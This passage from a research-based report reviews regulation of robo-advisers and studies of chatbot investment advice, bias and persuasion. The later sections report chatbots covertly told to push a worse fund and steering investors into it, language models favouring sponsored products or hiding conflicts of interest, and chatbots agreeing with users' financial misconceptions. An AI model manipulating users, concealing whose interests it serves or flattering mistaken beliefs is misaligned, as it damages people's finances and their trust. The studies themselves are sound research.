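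That duty could have been expensive. The SEC estimated the initial work at 25 hours for a firm with simple technology and 350 hours for one with complex technology, which Peirce found hard to reconcile with the tasks involved. Peirce also asked how a firm could be confident that it had found the one conflicted factor among thousands in a model. The SEC acknowledged that firms using software whose reasoning they could not explain might be unable to comply without changing it. This was a serious practical problem, particularly for language models, which the proposal explicitly covered, but it is also a reason for caution about using such software to advise clients at all.

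Several members of Congress objected too. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Wagner, they complained that the untested standard would apply even when a firm gave no personal advice. They accused the SEC of using the attention to AI as a pretext and said the agency should ask Congress for explicit authority if it wanted to regulate technology.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with others from Gensler's time as chair. The proposal had been "extremely controversial", according to freewritings.law (2025). The SEC said in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it did not intend to issue a final rule. If it wants to regulate the subject later, it will have to issue a new proposal.

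### The rules in 2026

Robo-advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The act prohibits conduct that misleads clients, and the SEC can win some of these cases by proving negligence rather than intent to deceive. Advisers must also have written procedures designed to prevent violations. Betterment broke this rule partly because its engineers had no reliable way to tell the staff who checked its disclosures that the software had changed.

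Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires a broker that recommends an investment to an ordinary customer to act in that customer's best interest and not put its own interests first. The 2023 proposal would also have covered a firm's use of technology in any interaction with an investor, whether or not it made a recommendation. Without it, a notification that encourages people to trade but doesn't recommend a particular investment is more likely to fall outside the rules on conflicts.

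The SEC continued to bring cases after it withdrew the proposal. In August 2025 it charged Vanguard over Personal Advisor Services, the hybrid adviser whose clients Rossi and Utkus studied. According to the SEC (2025), between August 2020 and December 2023 Vanguard rewarded its human advisers with bonuses, pay rises and sometimes promotions for persuading clients to join and stay in the service. In some documents, Vanguard told clients that the advisers received no such additional pay. Vanguard paid $19.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

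The clients Rossi and Utkus studied joined before that period, so the case does not undermine their findings about diversification. But it is another reason not to assume that clients who stay with a service benefit from it.

The Vanguard case supports Peirce's view that the SEC can punish conflicts under existing law. But in the Schwab, SoFi and Vanguard cases, the SEC mainly charged the firms with failing to disclose their conflicts properly, not with having them. Punishment also came late, with Schwab settling three and a half years after its misleading statements ended in November 2018.

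The 2023 proposal would not have closed the legal gap around general-purpose chatbots, since it covered only investment advisers and brokers.

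## How sound is the investment advice that AI chatbots give?

AI chatbots usually give sensible general advice, such as building up savings and buying broad funds. They are worse at adapting that advice when a person's circumstances change, and their recommendations can vary greatly depending on what users say about themselves. The main studies test what chatbots recommend, not what happened to users' money, so this evidence is less direct than the account records used in the robo-adviser studies.

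### Simulating a lifetime of advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected questions from ordinary people and simulated what would happen to someone who followed a chatbot's answers for life. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend in the coming year, and one asking how to invest their savings. They kept the 952 people whose messages were specific enough and did not appear to come from an AI.

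People's messages described their finances in an average of 43 words, and only a third of these descriptions mentioned a dollar amount. In a typical question, according to Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, someone asked where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each year, the program gave each simulated person a message from a survey respondent of similar age, income and job status, and replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, answered in up to 200 words. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the answer into amounts to spend and invest. The simulation then drew random investment returns and changes in income or employment.

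One of these people was 26, earned $68,810 and had saved $24,380. The message came from a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2's advice was to keep three to six months of expenses in a savings account, invest 15–25% of pay and spend the rest without guilt. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for broad stock funds and $5,400 for safe assets.

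The researchers compared the results with what the survey respondents were actually doing and with a life-cycle model. This standard economic model calculates how much people should save and how much risk they should take at each age, assuming they dislike risk and prefer steady spending.

### Where the advice improved on what people do

| | What respondents did | What the advice led to if followed every year |
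|---|---|---|
| Less than $10,000 in savings | More than 20% of every age group | Almost nobody after age 30 |
| Owned any stocks | About two thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Share of savings in stocks | About 30%, with no fall before age 55 | About 65%, falling after age 45 |

All three changes bring people closer to standard theory, which recommends an emergency reserve, broad ownership of stocks and less risk later in life. Individual stocks, crypto, gold and similar assets made up only about 1% of the portfolios GPT-5.2 recommended. By comparison, human advisers in the Boston study rarely encouraged index funds.

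The model often raised important subjects that users had left out. Only 6% of respondents mentioned having money within easy reach, but the model mentioned it in 84% of its answers. It also responded sensibly to users' worries. When users mentioned inflation or a possible recession, the model recommended a saving rate about 4 percentage points higher and a stock share about 2 points lower.

Most of the improvement comes from following the advice for many years. A single round of advice would have raised the share of respondents who owned stocks by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The simulated people also had an easier task than real ones, because they followed every recommendation exactly. The simulation left out mortgages, credit cards and other debts, even though "debt" was one of the most common words in the respondents' messages.

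### Rules of thumb, job loss and rebalancing

GPT-5.2 relied heavily on rules of thumb. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of the saving rates it recommended, and multiples of $5,000 made up 34% of the amounts it recommended saving. Rounding does little harm, because saving 20% of income instead of 19% hardly matters, and round numbers are easier to remember.

The rule for retirement does more harm. More than 98% of the recommended annual withdrawals were at or below 4% of the person's assets, a limit many financial planners use. The life-cycle model almost never produced withdrawals that low. Someone who follows the rule is unlikely to run out of money but may live more frugally than necessary.

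Choukhmane and colleagues summarise this caution with a discount factor, which measures how much a person values next year's spending compared with this year's. A factor of 0.96 means that next year's spending counts for 4% less. The factor that best fits GPT-5.2's advice is 1.034, as if people valued spending more the longer they had to wait for it. The researchers suggest a more charitable explanation, that a high target may bring people closer to the right amount because they tend to save less than they are told to.

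The advice after a job loss is harder to defend. When income fell by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even for people with plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely fell. Suppose someone with a $24,000 emergency fund spends $4,000 a month, and losing their job reduces their monthly income to $2,500. They could keep spending $4,000 for 16 months by withdrawing $1,500 a month. Some cuts would be prudent, but halving spending at once defeats the purpose of the emergency fund that the chatbot had told them to build.

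GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing. When a rising market increased a portfolio's share of stocks, the advice left nearly all of the increase in place, whereas earlier research found that real households reverse about half of it. Anna's robo-adviser sold some of her stocks after they rose, but GPT-5.2's advice would typically have covered only how to invest her new savings. Delayed rebalancing cost little on average in the French savings plans, but those plans held far less in stocks than GPT-5.2 recommends.

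The researchers solved some of these problems by giving the model a detailed prompt with the person's finances, expected returns and tax rules, and telling it to act as a professional trained in portfolio theory. The discount factor that fitted the advice fell to 0.99, retirees spent more of their savings, and spending fell less after a job loss. Rebalancing did not improve, so missing information can't be the reason for that flaw.

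Two other models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra, gave very similar advice when the researchers used the respondents' own messages. But when the researchers sent each message to GPT-5.2 five times, the recommended stock share varied, typically with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

### Separating the question from the answer

Messages from some groups of people led to less wealth than messages from others. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with messages from one group at a time. Incomes, job losses and investment returns were identical in each comparison, so only the messages and GPT-5.2's answers could cause a difference in wealth.

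| Whose messages led to less wealth | Difference in average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) | Stock share 2.9 points lower |
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong, compared with those who got none wrong | $46,000 (4.1%) | Stock share 1.6 points lower |
| People who had not recently asked AI about money, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) | Less saving |

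The gap between men and women could arise because they ask different things or because the model answers them differently. To separate these explanations, the researchers took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman", so the stated gender did not always match the writer's.

The table shows how many percentage points the recommended share in broad stock funds changed, compared with a message written by a man and labeled as a man's.

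| | "I am a man" | "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 0 | −0.54 |
| Written by a woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two thirds of the 1.50-point difference therefore came from what people wrote, and the other third from the label alone. Men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt and safe options such as certificates of deposit.

These figures describe the advice in a single year. The test did not measure the gap in wealth, although Vereckey applies the two-thirds share to it. The test used an explicit label that the respondents had not written, and Choukhmane and colleagues say its results are not directly comparable with the lifetime figures.

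The gender label has a small effect, about $54 less in stock funds for someone with $10,000, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 may have used gender to infer how much risk a person wants to take, or it may have reproduced a stereotype. In either case, a better adviser would ask the person directly. Labels such as "I am Black" had almost no effect, although the researchers note that developers' safeguards may detect such explicit statements but miss subtler signals such as names or dialect.

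### How much of a client's situation counts

A chatbot can mention a client's age, income and plans but base the portfolio on only one of them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, call this "heuristic collapse". They created 1,000 artificial clients and varied their characteristics independently, so that older clients, for example, did not tend to have higher incomes. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and the full GPT-5.4) then built each client a portfolio from the same 20 products.

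The researchers trained simple statistical models to predict these portfolios from the clients' characteristics and measured how much each characteristic contributed. They combined these contributions into a concentration score like the one for the German portfolios, where a higher score means the predictions depend on fewer characteristics. GPT-4o's stock allocations scored 0.78. For comparison, the score is at least 0.88² = 0.77 when one characteristic carries 88% of the weight.

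Most of the models gave the client's stated risk tolerance between 57% and 88% of the weight. Income hardly mattered, and age and time horizon had a small influence. The full GPT-5.4 model used more of the client's information. When the models had to search the web first, GPT-4o used more client characteristics to decide on cash and tax-advantaged accounts but fewer to decide on stocks. Searching also made GPT-5.4's portfolios more similar across clients.

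Ross and Lo argue that no single portfolio is right for a client, but that a suitable one should not depend mainly on one answer the client gives. This is reasonable, although risk tolerance should matter a lot, since standard theory also recommends very different portfolios for cautious and bold investors. Robo-advisers simplify too, but their questionnaires usually ask several questions, so the result depends less on any one answer.

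*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested more recent models, GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model received 1,000 complete client profiles five times and recommended a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for each client. Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the most influence, but goals, income, age and family situation also affected the choice in all three models. Depending on the model, 83% to 92% of the profiles got the same recommendation all five times.

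The same details affected the three models' recommendations differently. For a 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and 30 years until retirement, the estimated probability of recommending the riskiest portfolio was 4% for GPT 5.5, 17% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. Claude recommended riskier portfolios for a child's education than for retirement, while the other two recommended safer ones.

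Claude also gave women slightly riskier portfolios than otherwise identical men, the opposite of what GPT-5.2 did in the test with random labels. GPT 5.5 and Gemini showed no clear gender effect. But this test could easily miss a small one, because a half-point change in the ideal stock share would rarely move a client from the 60% portfolio to the 90% one. Borderline evidence suggested that Gemini gave non-white clients more cautious portfolios.

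When users leave details out, as most of the survey respondents did, a model must rely on its own assumptions. To look for these assumptions, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, asked three models to fill in Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire 100 times each, as if they were investors. GPT-4o's answers showed the most tolerance for risk, with an average score of 24.7, compared with 20.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.7 for Llama 3.1. GPT-4o scored 29.9 when it played someone in their twenties and 19.9 when it played someone in their fifties. A model may not advise investors in the same way that it plays one, but the results suggest that users who don't mention their age or attitude to risk may get different advice from different chatbots.

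### How models from late 2026 handle one uncertain answer

Relying heavily on stated risk tolerance is a problem partly because people describe their tolerance inconsistently. The American Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. Among the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% gave a different answer the second time. The financial crisis changed some people's minds, but the average answer barely moved, and a laboratory study with no crisis between its two rounds found similar inconsistency after six months.

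In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used these answers to test seven models, most of them released in the second half of 2026. They described 800 of the real households to each model twice, once with the household's 2007 answer about risk and once with its 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

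| Model | When the household's answer had changed | When researchers repeated the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The models' output was therefore steady when the prompt stayed the same but changed a lot when one answer changed. GPT-5.2's responses probably varied more because the survey respondents' messages were vague, whereas Bakshi and colleagues supplied a full profile and asked for a single number.

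Some reaction is right, because the answer does contain information. To estimate how much, the researchers used a standard formula for unreliable measurements:

best estimate = prediction + λ × (answer − prediction)

The prediction is the risk tolerance expected from the person's age, wealth and other facts. The weight on the person's answer, λ (lambda), depends on how reliable the answer is. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.47, and those facts explained 21% of the variation in answers, so λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33. If a person's circumstances suggest level 2 on the four-level scale and they answer 3, the best estimate of their true attitude is 2.33.

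By this standard, the models' swings should have been 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. The exact figure is uncertain, partly because the formula counts every change of answer as an error, even when people really had changed their minds. But some reactions were extreme whatever the right figure is. In another test with a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of 100 households when the answer was 0, regardless of age, wealth or time horizon.

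Warning the models that a client's answer was unreliable made some of them steadier, but it also led them to override clear preferences. With the warning, they told clients who refused any risk to put 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Having the models ask a clarifying question, as a human adviser would, worked much better. In a scripted test in which the client corrected a mistaken answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still adjusted their advice when the client confirmed a real change. Real users may not correct themselves so neatly.

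Lack of financial knowledge does not seem to cause the swings in the table above. *JFinBench* (2026) reports scores of 95.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 93.6 for GPT-6 Astra on Japanese professional finance exams. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat every publicly downloadable model in the comparison, yet it had the largest swing. Advising someone requires judging how much to trust what they say, in addition to knowing the rules of finance that exams test.

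### More cautious than professional advisers

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared chatbots with human professionals in *Financial advice behavior*. In late 2019 and early 2020, 190 private banking advisers in Western Europe read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and recommended one of seven portfolios to each. The researchers later gave the same descriptions to AI models. The 2025 draft covers ChatGPT and Gemini, and the version published in 2026 covers nine models, including several from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families.

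King's College London's summary of the published results, *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), reports that most of the models chose safer portfolios than human advisers did and adjusted them less to each client. With the most cautious AI set-up, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 with the average human recommendation, a difference of about one percentage point in annual return.

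Human advisers typically charge about 1% a year, and after that fee their recommendation would produce £190,300. If the fee were above 1.03%, the client would do better with even the most cautious AI. A robo-adviser that charged 0.25% and chose the same portfolios as the human advisers could avoid most of the loss to fees, leaving the client with about £220,000.

The £42,000 gap is the worst case. Some newer models recommended more risk than the human advisers did, and one set-up of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' recommendations.

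The finding that caution did little to reduce long-term volatility depends mostly on the seven portfolios and the assumed returns. In the draft, moving to the next safer portfolio lowered the expected return by about 1.07 percentage points a year but changed volatility over ten years by only about 0.35 points. A human who chose the safer portfolio would have made the same poor tradeoff. At Vanguard, by contrast, clients' volatility fell much more than their expected return when they joined the hybrid adviser.

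The human recommendations are also a doubtful standard. In the draft, advisers who took more risk with their own money were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to clients. The advisers' clients were also rich, and rich people can generally afford larger losses than someone with $10,000. The study is good evidence that most of the models were more cautious than private bankers, but it doesn't show that the models were too cautious for ordinary savers.

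### When users ask for a list of investments

*Biased echoes*, a set of four studies by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann published in *PLOS ONE* in 2025, reports the least favourable results. The researchers told ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini that an investor had $10,000, was 15, 30 or 50 years old, and was willing to take few, some or many risks. They asked for a table of investments with names, ticker symbols and amounts, and compared the 270 resulting portfolios with a low-cost index fund that holds stocks worldwide.

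| | Chatbots' portfolios | World index fund |
|---|---|---|
| American share of stocks | More than 93% | 59% |
| Share in the three most heavily traded stocks | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Share in actively managed funds or individual stocks | More than 51% | 0% |

The portfolios also held a larger share in technology and consumer companies than the world fund, and their funds charged higher fees. The researchers later tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose portfolios had the same weaknesses and were even more concentrated in a few industries.

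The second row, which the researchers describe as trend chasing, measures how much people traded a stock, not whether its price had risen. The most heavily traded stocks are often those of very large companies, which many index funds also hold. This makes the row weaker evidence of trend chasing than the Indian study's measure. The evidence that the portfolios were too concentrated is stronger, because holding shares in individual companies adds risk specific to those companies.

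The portfolios' results over the following 18 months are inconclusive. ChatGPT's and Gemini's risk-adjusted returns did not differ clearly from the world fund's, but technology stocks did unusually well in that period. Copilot's risk-adjusted returns were clearly lower, especially for cautious investors, possibly in part because the researchers assumed that savings accounts earned nothing.

In the remaining studies, Winder and colleagues used only ChatGPT and changed the prompt. Telling it that the investor did not want to pay management fees helped little, and 48% of the money still went into active funds or individual stocks. Asking it to avoid common mistakes, such as poor diversification and active management, worked much better. The share in active investments fell by more than 32%, and the share in heavily traded stocks was no longer clearly different from the world fund's, but the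 American share remained at about 80%. Yearly fund costs fell by just over 0.06 percentage points, or about $6 on $10,000.

A request for socially responsible investments had the opposite effect. The share in active investments rose by more than 29%, costs increased, and much of the money went into utilities. The portfolios' average rating for social and environmental responsibility did not clearly improve.

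### Why the findings seem to conflict

| Study | Models | What the models had to do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choukhmane and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra | Answer ordinary people's questions about spending and investing | Standard theory and people's actual behaviour |
| Ross and Lo | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and full | Build a portfolio from 20 products | Use of all the client's details |
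| Baeckström and Matkovskyy | Nine models, including GPT-5.2 | Choose one of seven portfolios | Professional advisers |
| Winder and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot, Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | List specific investments | World index fund |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Give a single stock share | The same household with a different answer |

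Suppose a chatbot tells a 30-year-old with $10,000 to put $5,500 into a fund of large American companies, $1,000 into Apple shares and $3,500 into bonds. This is good advice compared with what most people do, because the typical survey respondent had much less in stocks. A private banker might find it too cautious, since more than a third is in bonds. The stocks are badly chosen compared with a world index fund, because they are all American and a tenth of the money is in Apple. All three judgements could be right, since a portfolio can have a sensible amount in stocks and still hold the wrong ones.

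The simulation could not have detected some of the problems that Winder and colleagues found. It treated all broad stock funds as one investment, with the average returns of the American market, so a fund of American companies counted as being as well diversified as a world fund. The finding that GPT-5.2 favours diversified funds therefore does not rule out a strong preference for American ones.

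The questions differed too. A chatbot can give a good answer about how to divide savings between stocks and safer options without naming any company, but a request for ticker symbols encourages it to list some. This may partly explain why the PLOS ONE portfolios had 51% in active funds and individual stocks, while GPT-5.2 recommended putting roughly 1% in individual stocks, crypto and similar assets. The categories also differ, because the simulation could count an actively managed fund as diversified.

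Newer models probably also account for some of the improvement. ChatGPT 3.5 and the early versions of Copilot and Gemini are several generations old, and developers have since replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 too. But neither study tested its models with the other's question, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the questions. Of the models in the table, only those that Bakshi and colleagues tested are close to what people use in December 2026, and some of these already have successors. Bakshi and colleagues asked only for the share of money to put in stocks, so their results don't show whether recent models still favour American technology companies when a user wants a list of what to buy.

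## Do people follow AI advice, even when it works against them?

In experiments, people usually shifted their choices towards an AI's recommendation, though seldom all the way. Many did so even when the recommendation was bad for them, so the number of people who follow an AI's advice is weak evidence that the advice helps them. Most of these experiments used small or imaginary sums, and people may be more careful with their own savings.

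### How far Korean savers moved

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pension plans let them choose their own investments. In spring 2024, each employee divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, ranging from one that guaranteed the original sum to very risky funds. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their own. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how their portfolio did in a simulation of retirement savings.

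The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio, with 10% in the guaranteed product and 30% in one very risky fund. GPT-4o had used the same information to produce a conservative one, with 20% in the guaranteed product and 5% in that fund. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of the recommendation. Participants knew that an AI had made the recommendation, but not which model.

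After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of those who did, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the suggested change.

Some participants might have changed their portfolios anyway, simply because they had a second chance to choose. Choi and colleagues therefore compared the two groups and calculated the pass-through, the share of the difference between the two recommendations that showed up in people's final choices. Pass-through would be zero if everyone ignored the advice and 100% if everyone copied it.

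The aggressive recommendation had an expected return 3.123 percentage points a year higher than the conservative one. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was 1.221 points, after adjusting for what people had chosen at the start, so pass-through for expected return was 1.221 / 3.123 = 39%.

To take account of all eleven products at once, the researchers gave each portfolio a position on a line that runs from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one):

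position = Σ (aggressive − conservative) × (chosen − conservative) / Σ (aggressive − conservative)²

Each sum (Σ) runs over the eleven products, and each amount is a percentage of the portfolio. For these two recommendations, the bottom sum is 1,350. Suppose a saver copies the conservative portfolio but moves 10% of the money from the guaranteed product to the very risky fund. The aggressive recommendation has 10 points less in the guaranteed product than the conservative one and 25 points more in that fund, so the top sum is (−10) × (−10) + 25 × 10 = 350. The saver's position is 350 / 1,350 = 0.26, about a quarter of the way from the conservative portfolio to the aggressive one.

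After the same kind of adjustment, people who received the aggressive recommendation had an average position 0.368 higher, so overall pass-through was about 37%, with a margin of error from 30% to 43%.

### More risk, but not clearly better or worse portfolios

The recommendation people received mainly affected how much risk they took. Those who received the aggressive one held 13.7 percentage points more of their money in high-risk products, and their portfolios' volatility was 2.1 points higher. Both models had the same information, so a saver's risk could depend noticeably on which model they asked.

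The Sharpe ratios of the two groups' final portfolios did not differ detectably. The experiment could not test whether AI advice improves portfolios, because every participant received advice. The two recommendations differed by only 0.07 in Sharpe ratio, and that assumes the products' returns were uncorrelated. When the researchers assumed a modest correlation of 0.2 instead, the other recommendation had the higher ratio.

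The written explanation had no detectable effect either. Pass-through was 41% with it and 32% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, even one of 20 points. Better evidence comes from *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026), a randomised trial with real clients of a French robo-adviser. Some clients saw what had determined their recommended level of risk, but the trial did not find the increase in adherence expected from earlier research.

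### When the advice was deliberately bad

Neither Korean recommendation was clearly wrong, so following either one was not in itself a mistake. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* describes an experiment that included deliberately unsound advice. Canadian adults divided an imaginary $20,000 among stocks, bonds and cash. A short questionnaire classed them as growth, balanced or conservative investors, and most then received a suggestion from a human adviser, an AI tool, or a human using an AI tool. The table shows the average share people put in stocks, with the suggested share in brackets.

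| Type of investor | After a sound suggestion | With no suggestion | After an unsound suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 63% (80%) | 57% | 50% (15%) |
| Balanced | 47% (60%) | 41% | 35% (20%) |
| Conservative | 28% (20%) | 35% | 45% (75%) |

Unsound advice moved the average share invested in stocks by 6 to 10 percentage points in the wrong direction, at least as much as sound advice moved it in the right direction. Conservative investors who received unsound advice put about $2,000 more of their $20,000 in stocks than they would have without it.

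The regulator reports that people deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones. The sound suggestions were generally closer to what people chose without help, so this difference doesn't necessarily show that people recognised bad advice. For example, growth investors who received no suggestion were 23 points away from the sound stock share and 42 points from the unsound one.

People followed suggestions from the human, the AI tool and the human with an AI tool about equally closely. They followed the last of these most closely, but the differences could be due to chance. Their stated trust in the suggestions also varied little, whether the suggestions were sound or not.

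People's own reports are a poor guide to how often they follow AI advice. In one survey, more than 90% of participants who had already used an AI application for financial information said they had relied on it at least moderately for decisions. In the 2026 Harris poll described earlier, 27% of those who had asked a chatbot about money said they had followed its advice. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so neither figure represents AI users in general.

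### How one fund can be worse whatever happens

People can reasonably disagree about how much to put in stocks, so *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) instead offered a choice between two funds. One was a dominated product, meaning that it would leave the buyer worse off than the other whatever markets did.

A simple example shows how this works. Funds A and B follow the same index. Fund A charges $1 for each purchase and takes 4% of the final value, while fund B charges $3 and takes 2%. If a saver pays in x dollars each time, and G stands for the growth of the index over the life of the plan, the final values are:

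fund A: (x − 1) × 0.96 × G

fund B: (x − 3) × 0.98 × G

G is the same for both funds, so it does not affect which is better. Fund A is better when 0.96x − 0.96 is greater than 0.98x − 2.94, which is when the saver pays in less than $99 each time. A saver who pays in $50 each time ends up with 47.04 × G in fund A and 46.06 × G in fund B, while one who pays in $200 ends up with 191.04 × G in fund A and 193.06 × G in fund B. Neither the saver's attitude to risk nor a market forecast changes which fund is better.

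In the experiment, fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. By the same calculation, the dividing line is 66.7 units. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, between 15 and 100 units, before they saw the exact fees. The amount they had already chosen determined which fund was better for them.

### A chatbot that could steer people either way

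The experiment ran online in April and May 2026 with 2,300 investors. Some chose a fund alone, while others first exchanged messages with a human adviser or a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote. They did not tell investors that the chatbot had this instruction, and they gave the chatbot no arguments to use. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time.

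Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so after receiving advice.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a neutral description | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot described as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without special training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

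Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

Bad advice misled many investors in a group that usually chose well without advice. Fund B was better for people who invested at least 67 units, and 87.7% of them chose it when they had no advice. When a chatbot promoted fund A, only about 48% chose fund B. Some of these investors may have understood the choice less well than the 87.7% suggests, because picking the lower percentage fee also leads to fund B. That shortcut gives the wrong answer for people who invested less, and only 28.1% of them chose correctly without advice. When a chatbot promoted fund A, the better fund for them, between 74% and 86% chose it.

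Untrained humans steered investors less than the chatbots did, even though they earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting. Professionals came closer to matching the chatbots. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose correctly, compared with 34.8% across the two chatbots. That gap could be due to chance. Only 200 investors talked to professionals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled salesperson.

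Investors usually sent a single message to either kind of adviser, so longer conversations don't explain the chatbots' success. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 9, without telling it who the adviser was. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the chatbots' advantage. A model may favour writing like its own, but ratings by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Investors may also have trusted an AI more on a question about numbers.

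The experiment's main weakness is that investors had little at stake. Under its rules, someone who put the full 100 units in the fund each time lost about 6 pence on average by choosing the wrong one. This gave investors little reason to check a chatbot's reasoning, whereas a saver who stood to lose thousands of pounds might ask for the calculation or a second opinion. But differences in fund fees also look small in any one year, even when they become large over several decades.

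### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

The study described one chatbot as the bank's to test whether people discount advice from a source with something to gain. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted. Investors knew the bank could earn a bonus from their choice, yet they followed its chatbot about as much as the neutral one.

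That result is discouraging, but the disclosure was vague. It left out the size of the bonus and, more importantly, which fund would earn it. Investors had to infer that the chatbot was probably promoting the fund that paid the bank. The experiment's margin of error also allows for a modest benefit. The disclosure could have raised correct choices by roughly 10 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, which would have undone about a third of the damage.

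Research on sponsored recommendations suggests that a clearer disclosure may not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which persuasive chatbots led more people to select sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. They also cite tests by Wu and others in which commercial incentives led language models to favour more expensive sponsored products or to obscure the conflict of interest, so a firm can't safely leave the disclosure to the chatbot. Disclosing the likely cost in money might work better, but Greubel and colleagues did not test this.

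The law also relies partly on disclosure. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has generally required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require them to say whose interests the system serves. European financial rules forbid firms from giving staff incentives to recommend one investment when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to how firms program AI systems.

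They also propose a rule against recommending dominated products, which never pay more after costs than an available product with the same benefits and sometimes pay less. A firm could recommend one only if it documented a reason specific to the client. This rule would have blocked every harmful recommendation in their experiment without relying on clients to be suspicious. It would do little about the unsound advice in the Ontario experiment, because a portfolio with too much in stocks for a cautious investor can still earn more than a safer one.

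### Chatbots that challenge mistaken beliefs

A chatbot's persuasiveness can also help people. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people rate their agreement with common financial misconceptions on a scale from −100 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot about one they believed. When the chatbot had instructions to correct the misconception, agreement fell by 49 points compared with people who did an unrelated task.

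A chatbot instructed only to discuss the misconception did not measurably change average agreement with it. But 27.6% of the people who talked to the chatbot came to believe the misconception more strongly, by at least 5 points, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. Some people who wrote down their own reasons without a chatbot also became more convinced, but this happened less often.

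One possible reason is that the model did not reliably recognise the mistakes. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o to rate such statements, its average answer agreed with several of the misconceptions. Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that Eric So, one of the researchers, also blames ordinary chatbots' tendency to agree with their users.

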